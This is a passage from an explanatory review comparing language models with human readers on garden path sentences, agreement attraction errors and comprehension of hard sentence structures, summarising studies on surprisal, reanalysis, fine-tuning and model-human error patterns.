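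This is because these grammars give "remained" more than a tiny probability even when it is ungrammatical under every parse they consider. In the example above, dropping the right parse adds nearly 6 bits, or about 11 milliseconds at the usual rate. A better search procedure would not help, because it would change only which parses the model considers, not how likely "remained" is under each one. This is strong evidence against the idea that models, at least of this type, underpredict the slowdown because they consider too many structures.

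### Going back to repair the sentence

The older explanation of garden paths is reanalysis. In this two-stage account, the reader builds one or a few structures while reading. Usually the next word fits one of them, but when it fits none, the reader has to build a new structure from the words they remember or reread. This repair slows reading by an amount that need not depend on how improbable the word was.

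Reanalysis could explain the order of difficulty as well as its size, because some repairs take more work. Huang and colleagues list several proposals about what makes a repair hard, including how much of the old structure the reader has to discard and how much they have to revise who did what to whom. In a "found" sentence, the lamb remains part of what the girl found. In an "attacked" sentence, the reader must move the lamb from one clause to another. In a "fed" sentence, the girl changes from the one feeding to the one being fed.

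Ungrammatical sentences provide some further support for the idea that the extra time in garden paths goes on repair. Huang and colleagues' participants also read sentences such as "Whenever the nurse calls, the doctors stops working immediately". The slowdown at "stops" was only 57 milliseconds, against 202 for the "fed" sentences, even though no structure can make the sentence grammatical. Repair would explain the difference, because readers of the ungrammatical sentences have no correct structure to find. Huang and colleagues suggest that readers may have put the error down to a typing mistake or their own memory.

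Surprisal theory predicted the size of the slowdown, and its prediction was too small. Existing two-stage accounts rarely say how many milliseconds a repair should take, and Arehalli and colleagues point out that it is often unclear how to derive such a prediction from them. The failure of surprisal is therefore only indirect evidence for reanalysis.

If readers need extra time only when the structure they first assign to a sentence fails, the delay should be large on some readings and absent on others. Eye tracking tests this more directly than self-paced reading, which cannot separate the two kinds of reading because everyone has to keep moving forward. Timkey and colleagues tracked people's eyes as they read Huang and colleagues' sentences, and compared the results with 409 sets of surprisals. The surprisals came from many kinds of model, including Pythia models at different stages of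 training, grammars with between 1 and 1,000 parses, and models that randomly forget some of the preceding words.

The table gives the garden path effect at the revealing word, averaged over the three constructions, and the closest model prediction.

| Measurement | People | Closest prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Extra time on the word, when the eyes then moved on | 17 ms | 12 ms |
| Increase in how often the eyes jumped back | 92% | 8% |
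| Extra time to get past the word, when the eyes jumped back | 313 ms | 29 ms |

When people read without going back, surprisal predicted most of the slowdown, and the remaining difference was within the margin of error. The exception was the word after "remained" in sentences of the "fed" type, where people slowed by 33 milliseconds and GPT-2 predicted 11. When people went back to reread, the predictions were far too small, especially at the word after the one that reveals the correct structure, where people slowed by 584 milliseconds and the prediction was 29. Models with more parameters and more training predicted smaller garden path effects, so on this measure too, models become less like human readers as they get better at predicting words.

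No formula that converts GPT-2's surprisal into a single reading time can fit both garden path and ordinary sentences, even if it allows more time per bit for very unexpected words. Timkey and colleagues compared words with the same GPT-2 surprisal in the two kinds of sentence. When a word had between 12 and 15 bits of surprisal and readers went back from the word after it, they took an average of 802 milliseconds to get past that next word in ordinary sentences and 1,840 milliseconds in garden path sentences.

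They also calculated that, even at a generous 12.4 milliseconds per bit, the revealing word's surprisal would have to differ by about 34 bits to predict the low end of the human rereading effect. The highest surprisal that the model with that rate assigned to any word in their test sentences was 25 bits.

This is good evidence that something other than surprisal, as these models measure it, makes people reread, but weaker evidence about what they are doing when they reread. Timkey and colleagues think that rereading probably reflects reanalysis, but they also consider that readers may be resolving a conflict between two interpretations or failing to retrieve an earlier word from memory. Because they sorted readings by eye movements, the uninterrupted ones may mostly be those in which the reader never settled on the wrong structure.

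### Retraining models on garden path sentences

Even if many language models fail to predict the slowdown, another could still succeed. In *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (April 2026), Yoshida, Isono and colleagues report building a version of GPT-2 whose surprisals predict most of the human slowdown.

They did this by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small set of examples. The method, adapted from *Reverse-Engineering the Reader*, trains the model to fit human reading times. At each step, a program uses words outside the critical part of the sentences to estimate how many milliseconds of reading time go with each bit of surprisal. It uses this rate to predict the reading time of every word, then adjusts the model to reduce the errors. A penalty keeps the rate close to its original value. In early experiments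 without the penalty, training lowered the surprisal of the surrounding words, which raised the rate and inflated the predicted slowdown.

Yoshida and colleagues used Huang and colleagues' sentences and tested the model only on sentences they had left out of training. The training and test sentences shared no ambiguous verbs and no words in the critical region, so the model could not succeed by memorising particular words. The table gives the share of the human slowdown that GPT-2 Small predicted at the word after the one that reveals the correct reading.

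| Construction | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| "Fed" | 7% | 73% |
| "Found" | 19% | 83% |
| "Attacked" | 15% | 73% |

The fine-tuned model also put the three constructions in the same order as people did. When Yoshida and colleagues trained it on "fed" sentences alone, its prediction for "found" sentences rose from 10 to 52 milliseconds, about the full human effect in their data. Its prediction for "attacked" sentences rose from 18 to 49 milliseconds, well under half the human effect. So the model learned something that applies beyond one construction, though they did not look inside the model to find out what.

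More surprisingly, fine-tuning on garden paths improved the fit to reading times on ordinary text, for all three sizes of GPT-2 and all three collections of text that Yoshida and colleagues tried. But it made word prediction worse. GPT-2 Small's perplexity on the Natural Stories corpus rose from 53 to 80, and its accuracy on a grammar test fell from 82 to 80 per cent. Yoshida and colleagues regard its general abilities as largely intact. That is fair for grammar, but it understates the loss in word prediction, because the rise in perplexity is substantial.

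To check whether fine-tuning could make surprisal fit anything, Yoshida and colleagues tested it on a kind of difficulty that researchers usually attribute to memory. People read "attacked" more slowly in "the reporter that the senator attacked" than in "the reporter that attacked the senator", probably because they have to recall "the reporter" from further back. Fine-tuning worked poorly here. The best model predicted only 22 per cent of the slowdown, and in most cases fine-tuning worsened the fit to ordinary reading. So the method has limits, but this was only one comparison, with 24 pairs of sentences, and Yoshida and colleagues leave open whether more data would overcome those limits.

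### Does this rescue surprisal theory?

The result undermines one argument against the theory. Van Schijndel and Linzen, like Huang and colleagues, knew they had tested only some of the possible models, but they treated the consistent failures as strong evidence that no model's surprisal would be enough to explain the slowdown. Yoshida and colleagues have now produced a model whose surprisal is nearly enough, at least for self-paced reading.

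The fine-tuned model gives the theory much less positive support, because its surprisal partly describes the reading times it is supposed to explain. Researchers originally used language models because they learn from text, where frequencies reasonably approximate a reader's experience. A model's surprisal could therefore estimate human expectations without depending on reading times. The fine-tuned model's results show that the slowdowns are regular enough for a model to learn, but that would also be true if reanalysis caused them.

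The expectations it implies are also hard to believe. The penalty keeps the rate near its starting value, so most of the extra slowdown presumably comes from much higher surprisal on the critical words. But Huang and colleagues chose only verbs they had found in the same construction in a large collection of American English. Readers will have seen such sentences before, if not often, so it would be odd for them to treat one as nearly impossible.

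According to surprisal theory, some probability distribution predicts reading times, but the theory doesn't specify how to find it. Yoshida and colleagues recognise that if researchers can train a network in any way they like, they may always be able to produce a distribution that works, and then no result could count against the theory. They suggest two ways to make it testable again. One is to restrict where the probabilities come from, for example by allowing only natural text in the amounts a person might encounter. A strict version of that rule would exclude their own model.

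The other is to require that readers hold the competing structures in mind, with roughly the probabilities the theory assigns them. Researchers could then look for evidence of those structures in the brain. This requirement would also force a choice between surprisal and reanalysis, since a reader who already has the right structure in mind doesn't need to go back and build it. As long as surprisal theory describes only the result of reading and not the steps, both accounts could be true.

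Eye tracking offers a more immediate test, which Yoshida and colleagues did not try because they used only self-paced reading times. A word has the same surprisal whether or not the reader goes back. At the rates estimated from ordinary text, matching the 313 milliseconds of extra rereading time would require a surprisal difference at least ten times larger than GPT-2's. The predicted slowdown for people who read straight on would then grow by the same factor, from 12 milliseconds to over 120, but their actual slowdown is 17. A fine-tuned model that predicted both figures correctly, without a separate rate for garden paths, would be much better evidence for surprisal theory than one that matched self-paced reading times.

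## Verb agreement errors caused by a distracting noun

In agreement attraction, a verb agrees with another noun, called the attractor, instead of its subject. In "The key to the cabinets were rusty", the subject is "key", so the verb should be "was", but the attractor "cabinets" leads people to say and write "were". Unlike garden path sentences, which are correct but hard to read, these sentences are wrong and people often fail to notice. The wrong verb slows readers down less than it would after "The key to the cabinet". Language models make some of the same mistakes. Researchers know in some detail when people make them and when they don't, so they can compare people's whole pattern of difficulty with a model's, rather than a single effect.

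### When people make the mistake

In the usual speaking experiment, people hear the start of a sentence, such as "The key to the cabinets", then repeat it and finish it. Averaged over many studies, they wrongly use a plural verb 13 per cent of the time. After "The keys to the cabinet", where the subject is plural and the other noun singular, they wrongly use a singular verb only 3 per cent of the time. *Agreement attraction in comprehension* (Wagers, Lau and Phillips, 2009) quotes these averages and reports seven reading experiments. In one, 44 people read sentences like "The slogan on the poster unsurprisingly was designed to get attention", one word at a time. The table shows the average time they spent on the word after the verb.

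| Verb | After "poster" | After "posters" |
|---|---|---|
| "was" (correct) | 313 ms | 321 ms |
| "were" (wrong) | 365 ms | 333 ms |

The wrong verb slowed readers by 52 milliseconds after "poster" but by only 12 after "posters". When the verb was correct, the attractor made no reliable difference. Sixteen other people judged whether similar sentences were acceptable. They accepted 25 per cent of the incorrect sentences without an attractor and 55 per cent of those with one. Their acceptance of correct sentences hardly changed (93 and 91 per cent).

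Human attraction therefore happens mainly when the subject is singular and, in reading, mainly when the verb is wrong. The second restriction is less certain, because some earlier studies found that a plural attractor also slowed people down on correct sentences. Wagers and colleagues argue that this is because plural nouns take longer to read, and in their own data the slowdown began before the verb appeared.

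Closeness to the verb can't be the whole cause. In "The runners who the driver see during the commute", the subject "driver" is beside the verb, and the attractor "runners" is earlier, outside the clause. The attractor still reduced the slowdown at the wrong verb from 62 milliseconds to 10. A second experiment with the same sentences found a smaller reduction, and none when the subject was plural.

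### Searching memory for the subject

Wagers and colleagues found that attractors speed people up on incorrect sentences but don't slow them down on correct ones. This is evidence against the explanation that readers record the subject incorrectly, with the plural marking on "cabinets" spreading to the whole phrase "the key to the cabinets". If readers treated the phrase as plural, "was" should look wrong about as often as "were" looks right, and attractors should slow people down on correct sentences as much as they speed them up on incorrect ones.

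They propose instead that readers record the subject correctly and go wrong when they look it up. The verb provides cues, and memory returns the noun that fits them best, much as a search engine returns pages that match some or all of the keywords. "Were" needs a noun that is a subject and is plural. "Key" fits the first cue and "cabinets" the second, so memory sometimes returns "cabinets" and the reader doesn't notice the error. In "The key to the cabinet were", "cabinet" fits neither cue, so memory is much less likely to return it. If the verb is "was", "key" fits both cues and memory almost always returns it, which explains why the distracting noun causes little trouble in correct sentences. To explain why a singular noun causes little trouble after a plural subject, they treat singular as the absence of a plural marking, so a singular distracting noun has no number feature for the search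 to find.

Wagers and colleagues leave open when readers search for the subject. Readers may search at every verb, or they may predict the verb's form from the subject and search only if the prediction fails. The second version resembles reanalysis in garden path sentences, where readers also do extra work only after something has gone wrong.

### Attractors inside relative clauses

Linzen and Leonard (2018), in *Distinct patterns of syntactic agreement errors in recurrent networks and humans*, made the first detailed comparison of these errors in neural networks and people. They trained LSTMs on 1.27 million sentence openings from Wikipedia to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural. They gave the networks and 384 people the same openings, and the people chose between "is" and "are". Attractors increased errors for both, especially when the subject was singular, so plural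 nouns had the stronger pull. The networks also made errors in places where people make few.

The attractor's position affected people and the networks differently. The attractor "singers" is in a prepositional phrase in "The demo tape from the popular rock singers" and in a relative clause in "The demo tape that promoted the rock singers". People made slightly fewer errors with the relative clause than with the prepositional phrase, while the networks made many more. The error rates on relative clauses looked similar, at 22.6 per cent for people and 24 or 30 per cent for the networks, depending on their size. Someone who had tested only those sentences could have concluded that the networks were close to human.

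A second experiment used sentences such as "The bird that ate the worms near the trees". For people, the extra errors all came from making "worms" plural, and making "trees" plural as well had no measurable effect. For the networks, a plural "trees" had almost no effect on its own, but making both nouns plural caused more errors than making only "worms" plural.

Linzen and Leonard attributed the networks' errors to a rule of thumb that relative clauses are short. They tested openings such as "The lion that the tigers ate", where the next verb should agree with "lion". Lengthening the clause to "that the extremely hungry tigers ate" reduced the errors, as it would if the networks were treating the clause as finished by then. But lengthening the clause increased errors just before "ate", where the verb should agree with "tigers". The retrieval account does not predict this pattern.

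These networks had learned only to predict a verb's number, which is an unusual way to learn a language. *Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of the Processing of Syntactic Constraints* (Arehalli and Linzen, 2024) simulated six human experiments with LSTMs trained to predict words. These LSTMs reproduced both human asymmetries, but they made more errors than people overall and did not reproduce the effect of syntactic distance, meaning how far apart the attractor and the verb are in the sentence's structure. GPT-2 made fewer errors than the LSTMs, but its pattern of errors was no closer to that of people.

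*Assessing the influence of attractor-verb distance on grammatical agreement* (Zacharopoulos, Desbordes and Sablé-Meyer, 2023) found that transformers can also have trouble with an attractor in a relative clause. The researchers compared "The writer who knows the happy young journalists climb" with "The writer who knows the journalists the most climb", which has the same number of words but puts the attractor further from the verb. Both sentences should end in "climbs". They tested 34 people, a version of T5 trained to correct grammar, and GPT-Neo, which they scored on whether it gave the correct verb a higher probability than the wrong one. People and models both made more mistakes when the attractor was close. In that case, people still mostly got the answer right, but the models did little better than guessing.

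### Eleven transformers on two constructions

Most studies of attraction in transformers had used one model and one construction, the prepositional phrase. They had also concentrated on sentences where people show attraction, without checking whether models also showed it where people don't. Von der Malsburg and Padó (2026) addressed all three problems in *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*. They measured the verb's surprisal in eleven GPT, Bloom, XGLM and Gemma models with about 120 million to 4 billion parameters.

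Their sentences came from Wagers and colleagues' materials and used two constructions. One had a prepositional phrase, as in "The slogan on the posters unsurprisingly were designed". The other had an object relative clause, as in "The marines who the officer want to promote", where "officer" is the subject of "want" and "marines" is the attractor. For each construction, they varied whether the subject was singular or plural, whether the verb was correct, and whether the attractor differed in number from the subject, which made eight conditions.

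The table shows the average change in the verb's surprisal, across the eleven models, when the other noun differed in number from the subject. A negative number means the mismatch made the verb less surprising.

| Subject | Verb | Prepositional phrase | Object relative clause | Typical human result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | Wrong | −2.4 bits | −0.9 bits | Faster reading |
| Singular | Correct | −0.1 | +0.1 | No clear change |
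| Plural | Wrong | −0.4 | −0.5 | No clear change |
| Plural | Correct | 0.0 | −0.8 | No clear change |

In prepositional phrases, the models come close to the human pattern. All eleven show one large effect, in the same place as people. Nine also show a small effect for plural subjects with a wrong verb. This may not be a failure to match people, because Wagers and colleagues' prepositional phrase experiments used only singular subjects, and two studies of speech have found errors of this kind.

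In relative clauses, the expected effect shrinks to 0.91 bits, and the three XGLM models don't show it at all. In people, attraction was about as strong here as in prepositional phrases. No model reproduced the full human pattern, and the models also show effects where people show none. The strangest is in correct sentences with plural subjects, where "want" is 0.81 bits less surprising in "The marine who the officers want to promote" than in "The marines who the officers want to promote". If "marine" interfered with the search for a plural subject, it should make "want" more surprising. Ten of the eleven models showed this reversed effect. For singular subjects with a correct verb, the average effect was +0.1, but a mismatch made the verb less surprising for some models and more surprising for others.

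It is unclear why the two constructions differ. The prepositional phrase sentences used "was" and "were", while the relative clauses used verbs such as "want", which are harder to predict. Even the correct verbs averaged 11.2 bits in the relative clauses, against 5.5 in the prepositional phrases. If poor prediction were the problem, larger models should do better, but the Gemma models, which include the largest, were among the furthest from people. Von der Malsburg and Padó also consider whether training on many languages is the cause, and whether transformers differ because they can attend to the whole context while people search a limited memory. Another possibility is that the models have simply learned to copy people's attraction errors from the training text. Success on the first construction did not predict success on the second, but because the verbs changed along with the structure,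 these results can't show that the relative clause itself caused the divergence.

### A model with one memory search per word

If limited memory causes attraction in people, giving a model the same limit might make its errors more like theirs. A transformer's attention works a little like the search that Wagers and colleagues describe. At each word, an attention head compares a query with a record of every earlier word and combines those records according to how well they match. But GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, which amounts to 144 searches per word, while people make only one or two, according to theories of human memory.

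In *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference*, Timkey and Linzen (2023) built a recurrent network with a single attention head and tested it on material from an earlier human experiment. The attractor in that material could match the verb in number or in meaning. In "The drawer with the handles really open", "handles" is plural like the verb. In "The drawer with the knife really cuts", a knife is something that cuts. Participants in the human experiment memorised the verb, then read the rest and judged whether the verb was a plausible continuation. Both kinds of attractor made them more likely to accept a bad verb, and the two effects added up when a verb was wrong in both ways.

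To get a comparable figure from the network, Timkey and Linzen calculated the subject's share of the attention given to the two nouns when the network reached the verb. A lower share means more interference. Both kinds of attractor lowered it, and their effects added up as they had for people. But without an attractor, people rejected the bad verb 75 to 90 per cent of the time, while the subject's share was only 53 to 56 per cent. Number also had a stronger effect than meaning on the network's attention, whereas the two effects did not differ in people.

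GPT-2's surprisals also reproduced the human pattern, so attraction did not require the memory limit. The limit's main benefit was that it gave a single measure of interference. In GPT-2, one head showed attraction by number but not by meaning, and another showed the reverse, with no obvious way to combine them. The test sentences all used prepositional phrases, where ordinary transformers do well. Object relative clauses would better test whether limiting memory makes a model more humanlike.

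### How attraction develops during training

A model may also show attraction without doing anything like searching for the subject. In *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, Michaelov and Arnett (2025) followed small Pythia models through training, using ten versions of each size from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At each stage they checked whether the model gave the correct verb a higher probability than the wrong one, scoring each sentence type separately.

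At first the models chose whichever form of the verb was more common, regardless of the subject. They chose "is" over "are" almost every time, but "admire" over "admires". They then became sensitive to the word just before the verb, which is when attraction appeared. Accuracy rose sharply on simple plural subjects with "are" but fell on singular subjects followed by a plural attractor, which the models had been getting right only because they almost always chose "is". Afterwards the models improved on every type of sentence until training ended, and the larger ones improved faster and further. Most of these changes don't show in the average score, because gains on some sentences cancelled out losses on others.

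Michaelov and Arnett suggest that the first two stages reflect word frequencies and then two-word sequences, the same simple statistics that Michaelov and Levy found to match reading times best. Relying on two-word sequences could produce attraction after "The key to the cabinets", where the attractor is next to the verb. It could not explain human attraction in "The runners who the driver see", where the word before the verb is the true subject. Two-word sequences can't fully explain the finished transformers either, since von der Malsburg and Padó's prepositional phrase sentences had an adverb between the attractor and the verb. Still, the training results mean that a model's susceptibility to attraction depends partly on its size and how long it has trained, so a figure for one model is weak evidence about models in general.

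### Do models show more attraction than people, or less?

Published results differ on whether language models or people make more of these errors. Oh and Linzen argue that large models make fewer because they retain earlier words better. Zacharopoulos and colleagues found that models made more. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, also found more errors in a recurrent network than in people, on sentences with one long subject-verb link nested inside another. On the nested link, the network erred often enough to score below chance, while people stayed above it.

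Part of the conflict comes from the choice of measure. In von der Malsburg and Padó's averages, the wrong verb has 7.2 bits more surprisal than the correct one after "The slogan on the poster" and 5.0 bits more after "The slogan on the posters", where "was" is still about 31 times as likely as "were". A researcher who counts an error only when the model gives the wrong verb the higher probability would find none in this average case. If the model instead drew one of the two verbs at random according to their probabilities, it would be wrong about 3 per cent of the time. The table applies the same calculation to both constructions, for singular subjects.

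| Measure of attraction | Prepositional phrase | Object relative clause |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the wrong verb's surprisal | 2.4 bits | 0.9 bits |
| Reduction in the gap between wrong and correct verb | 31% | 28% |
| Errors when drawing a verb at random, without and with an attractor | 0.7% and 3% | 7% and 14% |
| Errors when choosing the likelier verb | None | None |

Attraction is weaker in the relative clause when measured in bits but stronger when measured in errors, because the models' probabilities favored the correct verb less strongly there to begin with. These figures come from averages, so a model could still give the wrong verb a higher probability in particular sentences.

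The models seem less susceptible than people to distracting nouns in prepositional phrases. Their error rate is 3 per cent, while people average 13 per cent when completing sentences aloud. In three of Wagers and colleagues' experiments, the distracting noun removed between 64 and 84 per cent of the extra reading time that the wrong verb caused, compared with about 30 per cent of the extra surprisal in the models. Comparing percentages avoids converting bits into milliseconds.

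The studies that report more attraction used different sentences. Zacharopoulos and colleagues put the attractor at the end of a relative clause, directly before the main verb, an arrangement similar to the one that had caused the most trouble for Linzen and Leonard's networks. They also helped their human participants by giving them feedback after every answer, and their main analysis left out anyone who scored below 70 per cent, although including everyone gave consistent results. Their T5 model did better than people on correct sentences, so even within this study, whether the model or people did better depends on which sentences are counted.

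Both sets of reports could therefore be right. The transformers in these studies are also small by current standards, with at most 4 billion parameters, and none of the results establishes how often today's chat assistants make such errors.

### From one construction to the next

Before von der Malsburg and Padó tested relative clauses, the evidence that transformers share this human weakness looked strong. Several studies had found it, and on prepositional phrases their eleven models agreed closely with one another and with people. A researcher could not have predicted the relative clause results from this evidence.

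Models can also match people in one language but not in another. *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction* (Turk and Neu, 2026) tests whether an attractor misleads more when its form could also belong to a subject. In English, people make more errors after "the elf's gardens" than after "the elves' garden", because "gardens" could be a subject and the possessive "elves'" could not. GPT-2 behaved similarly, with attraction of 2.0 bits for "gardens" and 0.5 for "elves'". German speakers also make more errors when the attractor's article is "die", which could mark a subject, than when it is "den", which could not. A German version of GPT-2 showed practically no difference, with attraction of 0.60 bits for "die" and 0.66 for "den". Turk and Neu count German as a match, but the model matched people only in showing attraction, not in being misled more by "die".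 In Russian, singular nouns that look like plurals mislead people, but the models did not reproduce this.

Von der Malsburg and Padó recommend testing several constructions and several models, and including sentences where people show no effect. A study that tested only singular subjects with wrong verbs would have found attraction in both constructions for eight of the eleven models, but it would have missed the effects that appear in models but not in people.

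An overseer has less evidence than these researchers had. Someone who proofreads a model's reports may notice that it makes the same agreement errors as a tired colleague, and start checking long subjects that contain plural nouns. That is reasonable for the kind of sentence in which the errors occurred. Before relying on the same approach for relative clauses, or for reports in German, the overseer would need to check some of those too, including sentences that look easy.

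## Comprehension questions on seven kinds of hard sentence

A comprehension question shows whether a reader understood the sentence, which surprisal and reading times don't. People and models can answer the same question, so their results can be compared without converting bits of surprisal into milliseconds of reading time.

In *Comparing human and language models sentence processing difficulties on complex structures*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2026) asked people and language models comprehension questions about sentences with seven structures that people find hard. They tested 31 models from five families (GPT, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek) and collected 5,380 human answers, ten for each sentence. They matched each hard sentence, the target, with a baseline sentence that lacked the difficulty.

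### The seven structures

| Structure | Target sentence | Question | Counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden path: "hunted" | While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | Did the man hunt the deer? | No |
| Garden path: "houses" | The complex houses married soldiers. | Are there complex houses? | No |
| Garden path: "saw" | The policeman saw the lights were off. | Did the policeman see the lights? | No |
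| Garden path: "hired" | The chef hired last month worked overtime. | Did the chef hire someone? | No |
| Double centre embedding | The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat. | Who did the student like? | The teacher |
| Interference | The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain. | Did the barber climb the mountain? | No |
| Depth charge | No head injury is too trivial to be ignored. | Can you ignore head injuries? | Yes |

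Three of the garden paths work like the "attacked", "found" and "fed" sentences in the reading-time experiments. The "houses" sentence is a new type. Readers take "complex houses" as an adjective and a noun, but "houses" is the verb and "complex" is a noun, meaning the group of buildings where the soldiers live. The baseline changes "houses" to "housed".

Double centre embedding puts one clause in the middle of another, which is in the middle of the main clause. The example means that the student liked the teacher, the teacher called the man, and the man sat. A reader has to hold three nouns in memory before reaching a verb, then match the verbs to them in reverse order. Interference sentences also strain memory, because "banker" and "barber" are similar descriptions that are easy to mix up. Their baseline replaces "the barber" with "you".

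A depth-charge sentence contains several negatives, some of them implied by words such as "too" and "ignored". "No missile is too small to be banned" means that every missile should be banned, however small. Likewise, "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" means that every head injury should be ignored, however trivial, but most people understand the head injury sentence to mean the opposite. The study counts the literal meaning as correct.

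### Who gets them right

People averaged 28.3 per cent on the target sentences. Guessing would score 50 per cent on a yes/no question, so something was leading them to the wrong answer.

The table compares them with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Amouyal and colleagues couldn't turn reasoning off in OpenAI's reasoning models, so they ran those models at low and high effort.

| Structure | People, target | GPT-5 low effort, target | GPT-5 low effort, baseline | GPT-5 high effort, target |
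|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hunted" | 13.3% | 32% | 27% | 87% |
| "Houses" | 18.5% | 45% | 80% | 81% |
| Depth charge | 28.0% | 83% | 94% | 82% |
| "Saw" | 29.7% | 45% | 53% | 92% |
| Double centre embedding | 32.3% | 98% | 95% | 98% |
| Interference | 36.9% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| "Hired" | 41.7% | 65% | 98% | 94% |

At low effort, GPT-5 averaged 46.8 per cent on the garden paths and 93.7 per cent on the other three structures. At high effort it averaged 88.9 per cent overall, and all of the improvement came from the garden paths. (Amouyal and colleagues report averages up to 1.5 percentage points lower than the plain averages of these rows.) GPT-5 is the newest model in the study, which included no Claude or Gemini models. Models released in 2026 may well do better.

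Extra reasoning did not help every model. It lowered the score of the smallest Qwen model, with 0.6 billion parameters, by an average of 26 points. Turning reasoning on raised the 8-billion-parameter Qwen's score by 20 points on double centre embedding but lowered it by 27 on the "hunted" sentences.

Averaged over all the models, the gap between model and human accuracy was 17 points on garden paths, 33 on depth-charge sentences and double centre embedding, and 37 on interference. Models came closest to people on garden paths mainly because they did badly there. Amouyal and colleagues suggest that the other structures mostly test working memory, which models have plenty of, while a garden path requires the reader to discard a wrong interpretation. This explanation fits Oh and Linzen's argument about memory, but the study did not test it.

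### The order of the seven structures

The second comparison tests whether people and models rank the structures in the same order of difficulty, regardless of the size of the scores. The closest match was o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model, with a rank correlation of 0.93 at low effort. Its order differed from people's only in two swaps between neighbouring structures, depth charge with "saw" and interference with "hired". GPT-5's scores give a correlation of 0.68 at low effort and 0.79 at high effort. High effort removed most of GPT-5's errors without making its order of difficulty any less like people's.

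Among the open models, larger ones generally ranked the structures more as people do. Larger models had fitted reading times worse, so a model can become more like human readers on one measure and less like them on another. The improvement may be partly because the small models did the task so poorly. The 1-billion-parameter Llama, which does no reasoning, scored between 30 and 35 per cent on the five structures where the example answer is "no", and 80 per cent on depth-charge sentences, where it is "yes". Its scores on the baselines were nearly the same. A model that usually said "yes" whatever the sentence would get much the same results, and its ranking would reveal little about which structures it found hard. A bias towards "yes" does not explain the human results, since people also did badly where the answer was "yes".

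Seven structures are very few for a correlation. A random ordering would reach 0.71 or more about one time in twenty, and 0.93 was the highest correlation among many models. The human order is also uncertain in the middle, where only about four points separate depth charge, "saw" and double centre embedding. An overseer could reasonably expect more trouble from garden paths than from nested clauses, but these results don't support a finer ranking.

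### Models that are too weak or too strong

The third comparison is direction, meaning whether a model does better on the baseline than on the target, as people do. Amouyal and colleagues found that models usually match people here unless they are too weak or too strong. The Llama models show this on interference sentences, all without reasoning:

| Llama model | Target | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
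| 1 billion parameters | 35% | 32% |
| 3 billion, trained to follow instructions | 51% | 80% |
| 90 billion | 93% | 91% |

The smallest model does badly on both versions and the largest does well on both, so only the middle one shows the human pattern. Amouyal and colleagues call this range the "sweet spot", and where it falls depends on the sentence structure. At low effort, GPT-5 is past it on interference and double centre embedding, but its scores still differ in the same direction as people's on depth-charge sentences and three of the four garden paths.

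To test the rule, they counted models that failed to show the human direction even though a smaller and a larger model in the same family both did. Six of the seven structures had at most two such exceptions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if coin tosses decided the directions in a family of three models, the middle one would break the rule only one time in eight. The count also treats any difference as a direction, however small. On the "hunted" sentences, the 1-billion-parameter Llama counts as humanlike because it scored 33 per cent on the target and 34 on the baseline.

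Only the "hunted" structure had many exceptions. With reasoning off or at low effort, just 15 of the 31 models did better on the baseline than on the "hunted" sentences, about what chance would give. All 31 did so for the "hired" sentences. GPT-5 at low effort got about 70 per cent of both "hunted" versions wrong, so being too strong doesn't explain why it failed to do better on the baseline.

### What counts as an error?

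The sentence "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" doesn't say what the man was hunting. The study took sentences of this kind, and the human answers to them, from *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025), by the same researchers. It counts "no" as the right answer to "Did the man hunt the deer?", but the 2025 paper acknowledges that the accurate answer is "Not necessarily". A reader who understands the structure perfectly might still think that a man hunting near a deer was probably hunting the deer.

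The baseline shows how often this could be happening. "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted" has no misleading structure, yet people scored only 19.1 per cent on it, about six points higher than the 13.3 per cent they scored on the garden path. About 81 per cent of people therefore gave the "wrong" answer when there was nothing to misread. In the earlier study, the corresponding difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.065). Plausibility mattered more. When the researchers replaced the deer with a child, whom a man is unlikely to hunt, many more people answered "no".

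GPT-5's results fit the same explanation. Its score rose from 32 per cent at low effort to 87 per cent at high effort, probably because the extra reasoning led it to answer according to what the sentence strictly states. It is less likely that the model was repairing a misreading, because at low effort it did no better on the plain version than on the garden path.

Some of the errors are real misreadings, though. The earlier study also used verbs such as "washed", as in "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly". Here "the boy washed" means that he washed himself, so the right answer to "Did the boy wash the dog?" is clearly "no". With these verbs, people did much worse on the garden path than on the plain version. The seven-structure study left these sentences out, although they would have been a clearer test.

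The earlier study also asked models to split each sentence into two. One correct answer, for example, was "The man hunted. The deer ran into the woods." Nearly all the models scored above 90 per cent on the plain versions, which suggests they understood the structure even when they answered "yes" to the question. They did worse on the garden paths, often writing that the man hunted the deer. People make the same mistake when they paraphrase such sentences.

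In *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, Ding (2026) found further evidence without asking questions. Ding gave 22 open models a garden path sentence, such as one where "the deer" at first seems to be what the man hunted, followed by the start of another sentence, such as "While the nurse washed". The garden path made the models more likely to continue with "the baby" as the thing being washed, roughly doubling the odds on average after Ding allowed for punctuation and the choice of verb. The effect was about three quarters as large as after a sentence in which the man really did hunt the deer. Adding a comma after "hunted" removes the garden path but leaves the hunting just as plausible, so a guess about what the man was hunting can't easily explain the difference. The first reading seems to keep influencing the models after the sentence has ruled it out.

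The share of errors that comes from misreading rather than inference varies by structure. At low effort, GPT-5 scored 33 points lower on target than on baseline for "hired" sentences and 35 points lower for "houses" sentences, so those structures clearly caused trouble. For "saw" sentences the drop was only 8 points. The baseline score there was already down at 53 per cent, perhaps because a policeman who saw that the lights were off arguably did see the lights. GPT-5's baseline scores average about 65 per cent across the four garden paths. So of the 53 points it lost on the target sentences, about 18 were due to the garden path, and it would have lost the other 35 anyway.

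Suppose an overseer checking a model's summaries of witness statements finds one that says the man hunted the deer, which the witness didn't say. The cause of the error affects where the overseer should look for others. If the model misread the sentence, awkwardly built sentences deserve the most attention, but if it filled in a likely detail, it could do the same with a clear sentence.

### Half a second per word

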